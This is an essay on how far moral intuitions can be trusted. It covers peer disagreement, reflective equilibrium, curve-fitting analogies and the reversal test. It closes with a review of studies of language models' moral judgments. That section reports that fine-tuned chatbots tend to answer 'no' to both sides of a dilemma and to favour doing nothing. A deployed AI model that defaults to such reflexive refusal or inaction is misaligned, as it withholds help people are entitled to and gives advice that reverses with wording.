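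One dissenter could outweigh a person's own intuition. Suppose, using the earlier probabilities, that a woman and her friend would each find a claim intuitive with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false, and that neither influences the other. She finds it intuitive and he does not. Her intuition doubles the odds that the claim is true, but his lack of one divides them by three. If the odds were even to begin with, they are now two to three, a probability of 40 per cent, so she should think the claim is probably false.

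This calculation assumes that he is as good a judge as she is. If he instead had a 60 per cent chance of finding a true claim intuitive and a 50 per cent chance of finding a false one intuitive, his reaction would matter much less, and she should be about 62 per cent confident in the claim. So she needs some idea of how good his judgment is.

### Who counts as a peer

An epistemic peer is someone about as likely as you to be right about the question at hand. According to the Equal Weight View, you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends who have always been equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. If one gets $43 and the other gets $45, each should become much less confident in their answer.

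The friends know they are peers because they have checked their sums many times before. Nobody has a similar record for moral intuitions, so people have to judge one another's reliability in some other way. Bedke reports that Robert Audi and David Enoch suggest the disagreement itself can be evidence. If one friend announces that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can reasonably conclude that the first has made a mistake this time. Likewise, if torturing an animal for fun seems fine to someone, that is a good reason to doubt his moral judgment.

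This reply can protect almost any belief. The man who despises a lower caste could treat everyone who objects as a poor judge of what people deserve, and so never have to reconsider. One way to prevent this is to require him to assess his critics without relying on the disputed claim. He could ask whether they have understood the question, know members of the caste, and have anything to gain from their answer. By these tests, some of them may well be better judges than he is.

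Adam Elga argued in 2007 that once people in a large moral dispute set aside everything they disagree about, they may have too little left to judge each other's reliability. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, so neither has much reason to regard the other as a peer. If Elga is right, disagreement is a bigger problem for narrower questions. Two people can agree about promises, cruelty, abortion and Switch, and still disagree about pushing the man in Footbridge. Neither can easily dismiss the other as a generally bad judge, so both should be less confident about Footbridge.

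### Whether philosophers judge better

Some philosophers reply that their intuitions are better than the public's because they have had years of practice with difficult cases. Physicists don't survey the public to learn how a particle will behave. If ethicists are experts in the same way, they can ignore much of the disagreement between people. They can also ignore most of the experiments on how wording and order affect intuitions, since the participants were usually not philosophers.

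Philosophers answer differently from the visitors to the Moral Machine. In a 2020 survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2023, 63 per cent of philosophers favoured turning the trolley in Switch and 13 per cent opposed it. In Footbridge, 22 per cent favoured pushing the man and 56 per cent opposed it. The rest gave other answers, such as "undecided". The experts therefore disagree among themselves, though they are less evenly divided than the public.

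The order in which philosophers consider cases also affects their judgments. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities, using cases about harming someone as a means, acts and omissions, and moral luck. They found order effects of similar size in all three groups. In one dilemma, 38 per cent of participants with a PhD in ethics judged a harmful act and a harmful omission to be equally bad when they saw the cases in one order, compared with 17 per cent in the other. Unless this difference was due to chance, at least a fifth of these ethicists would have answered differently had the order been reversed.

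The order of the cases also influenced which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. This is a worse sign than the effect on their judgments about the cases, because their reactions seem to have shaped the principles they might use to correct a misleading reaction.

A 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman addresses the objection that philosophers do not normally answer on the spot. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways to describe it. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue in question.

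The evidence for another bias is much weaker. In *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008) argued that people hold others to different moral standards from themselves, because participants answered differently about John and "you" in Switch. In 2013, Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich reported that changing who acts affected philosophers' judgments too. Their two experiments had only 102 and 49 participants, not all of them philosophers. Bedke notes that two other studies failed to reproduce the result, one of them by Tobia and Stich themselves with Gretchen Chapman.

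In 2022, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists showed some of the biases, though in some cases they did slightly better than the laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann concluded that this advantage was not enough to support the usual claims about philosophers' expertise.

These results don't rule out a modest advantage for ethicists. Most of the tests used hard cases on which philosophers disagree, and ethicists might be more reliable than other people about questions that nobody has tested. But philosophers who appeal to their expertise need evidence of it, and so far the evidence that their training protects them from irrelevant influences is weak.

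### Learning without feedback

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 on two conditions for trusting it. The subject must contain regularities, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them from prompt and clear feedback. Chess players lose when they misjudge a position, and weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. An ethicist gets no such feedback on her judgment that pushing the man in the footbridge case is wrong.

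A philosopher does find out whether other philosophers agree with her. A student whose reactions differ from everyone else's in the seminar may doubt them, or may give up philosophy. Either would make philosophers' intuitions more alike, whether or not it made them more accurate. This may have happened with intuitions about knowledge. Stich and Machery describe two studies by Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, in which philosophers judged cases of knowledge very differently from both laypeople and other academics. Starmans and Friedman suggest that philosophers may work in an "echo chamber of intuitions". The philosophers may instead have noticed something that the others missed, and the difference alone does not show which explanation is right.

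Ethicists do get feedback on other parts of their work. If a philosopher claims that her principle forbids the surgeon's operation and it doesn't, a colleague can prove her wrong. A colleague can also show her that she overlooked a difference between two cases, or that her argument depends on a false belief about medicine. Ethicists are therefore plausibly experts at working out what a principle implies and at noticing which details might matter. Someone who disagrees with an ethicist about Footbridge has good reason to listen to her arguments, but much less reason to defer to her intuition.

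People outside philosophy sometimes get feedback that ethicists lack. A nurse who has cared for hundreds of dying patients has seen which decisions they and their families came to regret. She probably knows more than most philosophers about what is at stake when a patient refuses treatment. But regret doesn't prove that a decision was wrong. A chess player can learn from a lost game that he misjudged a position, while the nurse gets no comparable correction if she misjudges how to weigh a patient's wishes against his life.

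## How to weigh intuitions that may be mistaken

A person can check moral intuitions against one another, even though there is no list of known answers to check them against. In the best-known method, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a person adjusts her principles and her judgments about cases to each other until they cohere. Rawls called the goal of this process reflective equilibrium.

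Rawls would have a person begin with her considered judgments. To identify them, she sets aside any judgment that she made without knowing the relevant facts, while frightened or upset, or when she stood to gain from the answer, as well as any in which she has little confidence. She then looks for principles that would explain the judgments she has kept. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she may revise either, depending on which seems more credible after she has thought about both.

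Someone who only removes inconsistencies from the opinions she started with reaches what Rawls called a narrow equilibrium. To reach a wide one, she also has to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and what Norman Daniels, who developed the method, called background theories. These include psychology, economics and views about what morality is for. Nobody could consider every principle and argument, so in practice people compare a few serious candidates.

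It seems wiser to keep moral judgments we have little confidence in, and give them less weight, than to discard them at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines someone with far-right commitments who feels some pull towards equality but has little confidence in it. If he discards that judgment, he loses the one thing that might have led him to better principles.

### The pond and the distant child

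Singer's two children make a good test of the method. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, describes the conflict roughly like this:

1. It is seriously wrong to refuse to save the child in the pond.
2. It is not seriously wrong to refuse to donate to famine relief.
3. It makes no difference to the duty to help whether someone's suffering is conspicuous.

Suppose that Anna has a comfortable salary, gives nothing to charity and finds all three claims intuitive. Rawls's filter already counts against the second, because she saves money if it is true. A hungry person has the opposite interest. Anna still accepts the claim for now, but with less confidence.

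Next she tries Singer's principle, that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. It explains the first claim, fits the third and contradicts the second. But it also requires far more of her than she expected. Even if she had already given away most of her income, she would still have to save another drowning child she passed. By the same reasoning, she would have to keep donating until another donation would harm her about as much as it would help anyone else. Anna is much more confident that she doesn't have to give this much than she was of the second claim.

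She considers a principle that requires her to help only people nearby. To test it, she imagines watching a pond in another country through a camera, with a button that would drain the water. It seems to her that she must press the button, so she gives up that principle too.

Then she imagines a road that passes a hundred ponds, with a child drowning in each of them every day. She thinks she would have to save a great many children but could at some point go home. This suggests that she must sacrifice a lot over her life, though not without limit, to help people in serious danger, wherever they are. But this principle would let her walk past a drowning child once she had given her share, and she cannot believe that would be permissible. So she adds a duty to deal with emergencies when nobody else can. Singer would object, since he denied that the presence of other possible helpers makes a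 moral difference.

Anna now widens her search. The evolutionary explanation for people's indifference to distant strangers gives her another reason to doubt the second claim. She also looks for evidence about whether donations reach the people they are meant for. Daniels required background theories to have some support besides the judgments that the principles already fit. If Anna's only reason for believing that aid never works were that she felt no duty to give it, that belief would not give the feeling any further support.

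She ends up rejecting the second claim as it stands. She thinks that giving nothing is wrong, but that she may keep much of what she earns. Someone else could follow the same steps and decide instead that conspicuous suffering matters, or that Singer is right about how much people must give. Rawls accepted that there may be no unique equilibrium, even for one person. T. M. Scanlon, a defender of the method, advises people who disagree to find the step where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. That is sensible advice, but they may also disagree about whose decision was better.

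### Coherent prejudice

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that the moral beliefs people hold most firmly are the most credible. If they are not, making them coherent may only produce a coherent set of false beliefs. The man who despises a lower caste could do what Anna did and end up with a tidy principle that ranks people by birth.

Defenders reply that this describes a narrow equilibrium. In a wide one, the man has to take seriously the arguments for equality and consider how his caste came to power, what members of the other caste can do with the same schooling, and the fact that people brought up elsewhere do not share his reaction. A defender can even treat Singer's evolutionary argument against the reaction to Footbridge as another background theory, and revise the judgments it discredits.

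Singer thought a method that could absorb every criticism in this way was "close to vacuous". Scanlon accepts most of the charge. He says that the method lets every kind of judgment and principle compete on equal terms, but that it still rules out trusting or excluding a whole class of judgments in advance.

The wide version's reply works well against prejudices that depend on something a person can discover to be false, but less well against a man who hears all the evidence and gives it no weight. The encyclopedia compares him to a creationist who follows scientific procedure and still reaches unreasonable conclusions. The comparison is fair, except that other scientists can show the creationist fossils. More importantly, the method lets Anna decide which side to revise each time, and she could easily always make the convenient choice. Several philosophers have therefore looked for rules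 about which intuitions deserve the most trust.

### Sidgwick's conditions

Sidgwick tested the rules of ordinary morality against his four conditions for self-evidence, and most of the rules failed. To pass, a rule had to be clear, survive careful reflection, be consistent with other principles and have the agreement of experts.

Nearly everyone agrees that people should keep their promises. Sidgwick asked whether this includes promises obtained by fraud, promises to people who have since died, and promises that would now harm the recipient if kept. If the rule stays vague, it fails the condition of clarity. If someone makes it precise enough to answer these questions, other people stop agreeing with it.

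His own principles also had problems. It seemed self-evident to him that a person should give everyone's good equal weight, but also that she could reasonably put her own happiness first. He never found a satisfactory way to reconcile the two. Many competent philosophers also deny that people must always be impartial. The conditions are useful for exposing principles that seem obvious only because they are vague, but a person who accepted only principles that met them would have very little left to reason with.

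### Formal intuitions

Huemer's rules are less strict. He thinks people should rely on a large body of intuitions that fit together instead of on any single one. They should discount intuitions that few others share or that are specific to one culture, and distrust those that serve their own interests or would have helped their ancestors reproduce.

He sorts intuitions by how general they are. Intuitions about cases, such as the child in the pond, arouse emotion, and evolution and culture have had many chances to shape them. Very abstract principles arouse little emotion, our ancestors probably did not think about them, and most cultures have no clear position on them. Rules in between, such as the rule against adultery, may have the faults of both.

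Huemer trusts formal intuitions most. These limit how evaluations can fit together but do not themselves evaluate anything. His main example is that "better than" is transitive, which means that whatever is better than B is also better than anything worse than B. It is hard to see how self-interest or upbringing could have produced this intuition.

However, as Huemer himself points out, abstract claims also mislead people. People judge a generalization by the examples that come to mind, and often those examples are all of one kind. Suppose two assassins shoot at the same man, and the faster bullet kills him. The assassin who fired it caused his death, but the other bullet would have killed him anyway. This case contradicts the plausible generalization that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first.

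In ethics too, a judgment about a case can show what is wrong with a principle. In 1972, Michael Tooley defended abortion with a principle that, in simple form, says a being has a right to something only if it is capable of desiring it. That sounds reasonable when we picture healthy adults, but Tooley had to qualify it to cover people who are unconscious and people whom others have conditioned not to want their freedom.

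Huemer thinks that formal principles escape this problem because people can see why they must be true. Philosophers call an apparent counterexample to transitivity a paradox, whereas they give up the claim about causes. But one of the six formal principles he lists seems to overgeneralize. It says that if it is wrong to do one thing and wrong to do another, it is wrong to do both. A doctor might have two drugs that would cure her patient together, but each would kill him if given alone. She is not going to give him either, so it would be wrong to give him the first and wrong to give him the second, but right to give him both.

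This matters because Huemer uses the principle to put pressure on deontologists. He imagines two acts with these effects on two people's welfare:

| | Effect on the first person | Effect on the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 alone | −1 | +2 |
| Act 2 alone | +2 | −1 |
| Both acts | +1 | +1 |

A deontologist may have to say that each act is wrong because it harms someone, but doing both acts leaves both people better off, so it is hard to object to. Huemer offers a more careful principle, that it is wrong to do both if the first act is wrong and the second would still be wrong once one had done the first. The example of the doctor's drugs does not refute this version, but the version lets a deontologist reply that the second act stops being wrong when it comes with the first, just as giving the second drug does. Huemer mentions this reply and leaves the question open.

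Even true formal principles settle few moral questions. A man who despises a lower caste can still rank everybody transitively. When several intuitions together conflict with transitivity, as in the argument for Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, we can infer from the principle that at least one of them is false, but not which one.

Huemer's other rules also need care. He lists slavery among practices that many cultures have accepted, so his rule about culture would seem to discount the modern intuition that slavery is wrong. He could answer that slave owners profited from their view, and that the modern intuition fits well with others about suffering and impartiality. That answer is convincing, but it relies on weighing all the rules together, which people can do in different ways.

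### Principles or cases

Singer favors abstract intuitions more strongly than Huemer does. He suggested in 2005 that some moral judgments, such as the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, have a rational basis that does not depend on our evolutionary history. He would build a theory from these judgments and use it to overrule the reaction to Footbridge.

Kamm, by contrast, collects her judgments about many cases. When a judgment conflicts with a simple principle, she looks for a more complicated principle that would account for all of them, rather than assuming the judgment is mistaken. To test whether distance matters, she compares two cases in which she alone can save a drowning child, by putting $500 into a machine that will scoop him out of the water. The child is in a pond beside her in one case and far away in the other. Kamm thinks she has a stronger duty to the child who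 is near, whereas Anna, with her camera and button, felt no such difference.

Kamm's approach can expose principles that are simple only because their author stopped looking for counterexamples. If philosophers had ignored every case that did not fit, they might never have noticed that it can matter whether someone uses a victim as a means. But a complicated principle can be made to fit any set of intuitions, including mistaken ones. Peter Unger, who shares Singer's view of famine relief, extracted rules from people's reactions to invented cases. One rule, as Huemer reports it, is that it is harder to justify moving a person into an object than moving the object into the person. Unger thought such rules silly and concluded that many of the reactions were flawed.

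As a safeguard against this, Kamm asks whether a principle that fits her judgments also expresses something that could plausibly matter, such as a person's right not to be used. Unger's rule would fail that test. But a philosopher who has spent months fitting a principle to her own reactions may find it easy to see something important in it.

### Fitting a curve to noisy data

Scientists face a similar choice when they draw a curve through measurements that contain errors. A wiggly enough curve will pass through every point, but some of its bends will follow the errors, so it will predict new measurements badly. The noisier the data, the simpler the curve they should prefer. The economist Robin Hanson applied this to ethics in *Why health is not special*, arguing that people who expect more error in their intuitions should prefer simpler principles that depend less on context.

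Suppose a simple theory agrees with someone's intuitions about eight cases out of ten, and a rival adds two exceptions and agrees with all ten. She has no other reason to believe in the exceptions, so before considering the cases she thinks the simple theory is ten times as probable as its rival. Suppose also that each intuition has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Then only the two cases on which the theories disagree can help her choose between them.

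| Chance that each intuition is wrong | How strongly the two cases favour the rival | Final odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 to 1 | About 8 to 1 for the rival |
| 24% | About 10 to 1 | About even |
| 40% | 2.25 to 1 | More than 4 to 1 for the simple theory |

If her intuitions are usually right, two that conflict with the simple theory are a serious problem for it. If they are wrong two times in five, she should expect some to conflict even with a true theory, so she should mostly ignore these two.

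Hanson defended an extreme version of this idea in a blog post, *Minimal Morality*. He thought that moral intuitions contain so much error that people should trust only the simplest pattern in them. In his view, that pattern is that it is usually fine to do what you want if no one else cares, such as picking up a dropped pencil or scratching an itch. This led him to a view close to the economist's standard of efficiency, on which outcomes are better when people get more of what they want.

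Nick Beckstead (2013), who credits Hanson with the comparison, draws a more moderate lesson in his dissertation. He argues that philosophers should ask which whole classes of judgments a theory gets right or wrong, rather than dismiss it because of a few counterexamples, and should give more weight to considerations such as simplicity.

Immanuel Kant plausibly made the mistake of moral overfitting, which is fitting a moral theory to errors in the data. He held that everyone must treat humanity in any person as an end, but he also accepted the superiority of husbands over wives. Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, suggests viewing the second claim as an extra parameter that makes Kant's theory match what people around him took for granted. Someone who distrusted such additions might have noticed that this one was arbitrary, even without knowing that it was false. Powers has a similar worry about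 modern work on trolley problems, in which philosophers repeatedly revise their principles to fit increasingly strange cases.

The analogy with curve fitting fails in several ways, though. A simple curve tends to average out random errors because they point in different directions, but prejudices often point the same way. If everybody in a society believes that people of high birth matter more, the simplest theory that fits their judgments will include that belief, and a philosopher who ignores the exceptions will ignore the few judgments that are right. Simplicity helped with Kant only because he already had a principle that applied to everyone.

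Scientists can also test a curve on measurements they did not use to draw it. Powers doubts that ethicists could do the same, because they have no obvious way to choose which judgments to hold back and no observations that could show a prediction was wrong. Without such tests, it is hard to know how much weight to give simplicity. Powers would use it only to break ties. W. D. Ross saw no reason to expect the truth about duty to be simple, and anyone who agrees with him would not have started with odds of ten to one.

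Hanson's principle faces another problem. Nobody else has a stake in the pencil or the itch, so we cannot learn from these cases what to do when people want incompatible things. Extending the pattern to such conflicts assumes, without evidence, that it holds there too. Some intuitions are also more reliable than others. The order of the cases changes many people's judgments about Switch, but that is a poor reason to expect a 40 per cent chance of error in the judgment that the surgeon may not operate. An exception based on a strong and stable intuition deserves more respect than one based on a reaction to the tenth variation on a trolley case.

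### When intuitions share a source

When several intuitions support the same claim, the strength of their combined support depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

Huemer imagines six witnesses to a robbery. Two of them, questioned separately, give the same license plate number for the getaway car, and the other four give four different numbers. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective can still be confident of the number that two of them gave. If the witnesses were guessing at random, the chance that any two would agree would be only about one in 145 million. Huemer concludes that even if only a third of our moral intuitions were accurate, the accurate ones might stand out because they would cohere, while the rest would be wrong in various ways.

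The calculation depends on the witnesses not having spoken to each other. Suppose Anna has three intuitions in favour of a moral claim, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and that she began with even odds. If they are independent, she multiplies the ratios:

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

If the odds on a moral claim start even, and three independent intuitions are each three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the odds become 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 per cent. But if one bias produces all three intuitions, so that having any of them guarantees the others, the second and third add nothing, and the odds are about 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. If the bias would have produced the intuitions whether or not the claim was true, they are not evidence for it and the odds stay even.

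She usually won't know whether her three intuitions are independent or have a common source. Suppose that each would occur with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false. If she thinks a common source is as likely as not, her odds should be about 5 to 1, which is much closer to the 3 to 1 for a common source than to the 27 to 1 for independent intuitions. Even a 10 per cent chance of a common source reduces 27 to 1 to about 14 to 1. If the claim were false, three independent intuitions would all favour it less than 3 per cent of the time, while three with a common source would do so 30 per cent of the time. A small chance of a common source therefore accounts for most of the probability that all three would favour a false claim.

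This weakens Huemer's argument from coherence, because biases can cohere too. He suspects that natural selection favoured the intuitions that people owe more to their relatives, that loyalty to one's own society is a virtue and that humans matter far more than other animals. These intuitions fit together rather well because they all favour those who are close or similar to us. A philosopher could build an elegant theory on them without having three independent reasons to believe it.

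Someone who cites Transplant, Footbridge and ten similar counterexamples to consequentialism may be reporting one reaction twelve times. Her case would be stronger if it also drew on intuitions that, if mistaken, would be mistaken for different reasons. Agreement between people with opposed interests is useful for this reason. If landlords and tenants both think a rule about rent is fair, self-interest is unlikely to explain their agreement.

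### The reversal test

In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for bias towards keeping things as they are. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, she should ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If she thinks both would be bad, she believes the present level is better than nearby levels, and she should be able to explain why. If she can't, she has reason to suspect she favours it merely because it is the present level.

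Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence. Many people think it would be bad to raise everyone's intelligence by medical means, but few think it would be good to lower it. It would be surprising if the current average were exactly right. The reversal test does not show that raising intelligence would be good, because an opponent might answer that evolution has already balanced its benefits against its costs, or that the treatment would be risky or leave some people behind. Bostrom and Ord thought such answers could succeed, but that opponents should have to give them.

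Bostrom and Ord also described a harder version, the double reversal test. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and a safe treatment would permanently raise intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than people were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would put poison back into the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord take these answers as strong evidence that the treatment would have been good even without the poison.

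That inference is open to doubt, because poisoning the water is an act and letting intelligence rise is an omission. Someone who judges harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions would refuse to poison anyone, whatever level of intelligence she thought best. To tell whether her refusal reflects her view of acts or her view of intelligence, she could ask whether she would be sorry to hear that the poison would remain in the water if no one did anything.

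Anna can apply the simpler test to her own conclusion. Suppose she gives 5 per cent of her income, and thinks that 10 would be too much to ask and that 1 would be shameful. She should ask why the right figure is so close to the one she is used to. She may have a good answer, since each further donation is a greater sacrifice than the last, and her duty has to end somewhere. But if she would have found 10 per cent just as obvious had she grown up among people who gave that much, her feeling about 5 is poor evidence.

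The test is useful only for quantities that could go up or down, and only when the objection to a change is that its results would be bad. It does not help with Footbridge, because the bystander either pushes the man or leaves him alone, and people who object to pushing already know that it would save more lives.

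## The moral judgments of language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting large amounts of human text. That text is full of moral judgments, so the models may have picked up people's moral mistakes. A moral illusion requires an intuition, and nobody knows whether anything ever seems true to a language model. But researchers can give models and people the same dilemmas and compare their answers.

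### Saying no to both questions

In a study covered by 404 Media's news article *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, language models often contradicted themselves by answering "no" to two versions of a moral question that asked about opposite choices. In the article's example, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help.

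*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the answers of GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 to 22 problems with those of 285 people from a representative American sample. Nine of the problems, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the good of a group, and the models' answers to these were more altruistic than the people's. The other thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide. In these, the models usually favoured doing nothing, and did so more often than the people did.

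*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models favoured inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. A strict deontologist would also refuse to act when acting breaks a rule, but she would act when the rule requires it. A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas and found that most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". Rewording a question could therefore reverse their advice, while people's answers changed much less. The models showed both biases again in a third study, which used everyday problems from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

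The fourth study looked for the cause of these biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The first had only learned to predict text. The second had also gone through fine-tuning, the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot. The third, called Centaur, had learned from the results of psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases, and Cheung and colleagues concluded that the biases probably come from fine-tuning rather than from the text the model first learned to predict. This evidence comes from one family of models, but it is better than what debunkers usually have about people, because nobody can compare a person's intuitions before and after one part of her upbringing.

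It is less clear why fine-tuning has this effect. Companies commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. People condemn omissions less than acts, so raters may mark a chatbot down less for advising someone to do nothing than for advising them to act.

### The deer and the debt

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests language models for omission bias on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car and it lies badly injured in the road. In the first version, your friend will put it out of its misery if you ask. In the second, he will do so unless you stop him. Lee and colleagues count answering "no" to both asking him and stopping him as omission bias, and answering "yes" to both as action bias. A model that would stop him but not ask him consistently favours leaving the deer alive, and one that would ask him but not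 stop him consistently favours killing it. They count neither of these patterns as a bias, because thoughtful people might hold either view.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
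| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the least, but only because it often made the opposite mistake.

These rates are higher than one should expect on ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer each dilemma in the roles of five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept only the dilemmas on which the roles firmly disagreed. On average, the eight models answered "no" twice on about 30 per cent of these, compared with 17 per cent of a random sample from the full set. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether models are more biased than people.

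The two versions separate a preference for inaction from a preference about what happens to the deer. Saying "no" to both can still be defensible, because someone who thinks the deer's death and its suffering are about equally bad may reasonably decide not to interfere either way. Two noes are harder to defend in another dilemma, about a man who has promised to repay a relative who no longer needs the money. If the promise is a good enough reason to let a scheduled transfer go through, it also seems a good enough reason to schedule one.

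A more serious problem is that a model always shows omission bias by answering "no" twice, so one that tended to produce the word "no" would get the same score as one that favoured inaction. Cheung's team found both tendencies in the same models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a tendency to answer "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. When the answers in English were changed from the neutral A and B to "yes" and "no", models chose "no" between 31 and 203 per cent more often than they had chosen B, depending on the model.

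Lee's team also tried to reduce the bias. Asking a model to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle before answering, made two noes less common on average but two yeses more common. Asking it to argue against its first answer, or to imagine the reversed situation, made two noes more common. By contrast, people became more consistent in the experiment that showed them pairs of cases side by side, though the models had to imagine the second case themselves. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has produced a tentative "no", the reasoning that follows may only rationalize it.

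### Words, positions and verdicts

A model that answers "no" to "Do you approve?" may be rejecting the act, or it may be biased towards the word "no" or towards whichever option comes last. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these possibilities by asking either whether the model approved or whether it opposed the act, printing the options in both orders, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The experiment tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3 Flash, on twenty dilemmas in 1.35 million trials.

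Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.91 towards "no" when "no" came last, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias. The word accounted for 0.70 of this and its position for 0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased when it answered "yes" or "no", but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer. It leaned towards approving when asked whether it approved, and towards opposing when asked whether it opposed. An opposite bias towards the word "no" may have hidden this tendency when it answered "yes" or "no".

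Huang found at least one such bias in every model and setting, though all were small in Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning. More reasoning reduced some biases but not others. The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided. Framing effects also seem to be weaker in people who have strong attitudes about the question.

The models seemed much more consistent when they could say what they would do in their own words. Two other models classified these statements and agreed with each other on 99.3 per cent of them, and the decisions closely matched each model's numerical ratings of the same options. So some of the inconsistency in earlier studies probably came from the answer format. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) had already found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's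 answers. They concluded that earlier comparisons between models and people were unsound.

The models in the first study of amplified biases are now old, as are most of those in Lee's main comparison. Huang tested much more recent models but did not measure omission bias, and companies have released newer models since. None of these studies shows whether the newest models favour inaction, separately from any tendency to answer "no".

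### Details that may matter

A model's answer should sometimes change when the description of a case changes, because some changes are morally relevant. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, give the example of someone who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but might do so for her own child. They took dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and wrote up to three variations of each. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with family or friends.

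One study tested 22 models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude up to Sonnet 4.5. Most of the changes to the dilemmas made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect on the models. Among 132 people who answered questions about twenty of the dilemmas, it had the smallest effect, at 8 points, compared with 12 for a close relationship and about 10 for vivid suffering.

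Whether these shifts are mistakes depends on what was changed. If the victims suffer equally in both versions, a vivid description gives no new reason to help them. Many people think a family relationship does give a reason, though a strict utilitarian would disagree. Spelling out a benefit may tell the reader something new or only draw attention to what she already knew.

A model's agreement with people about the original dilemmas did not reliably predict whether it would change its answers where people did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65 per cent of the twenty dilemmas, and a small model called OpenHermes on only 35 per cent. Yet OpenHermes's responses to vivid suffering were closer to people's, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Twenty dilemmas are too few to rank the models, but the result suggests that a model that gives ordinary answers to familiar questions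 may not do so when the details change.

Instructions can change a model's answers too. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 27 trolley problems to 14 models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3. They told each model to follow one of ten outlooks, such as utilitarianism, deontology, family loyalty or self-interest. The answers varied considerably with the outlook. They were closest to people's when the models were told to favour altruism, fairness or virtue, and often controversial when they were told to favour family, the law or themselves. The study shows how models apply a moral view they are told to adopt, but it is weak evidence about how they would answer without the instruction.

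### Consistent, human-like or correct

Ding and colleagues compared the models with players of an online game. In one problem, the only way to save five people is to divert the trolley onto yourself. Of nearly 14 million votes, 62 per cent were against pulling the lever, while every model chose to pull it. Neither the models' agreement with one another nor their disagreement with most players shows who was right. The players may have been saying what they would do rather than what they thought they should do, and a model has no life to lose when it chooses self-sacrifice.

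A model's answers can be consistent without matching people's, and answers that are consistent and match people's can still be wrong. For example, a model trained on the writings of slave owners might give answers that defend slavery in every version of every question and match the slave owners' views perfectly.

Researchers often treat similarity to people as the goal. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models on dilemmas about self-driving cars. Commercial models and the larger open ones came fairly close to human preferences, such as saving more lives and saving humans before animals, but updates did not reliably bring a model closer. The choice of which people to compare models with also matters. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, describes a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western populations and underestimated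 those of others.

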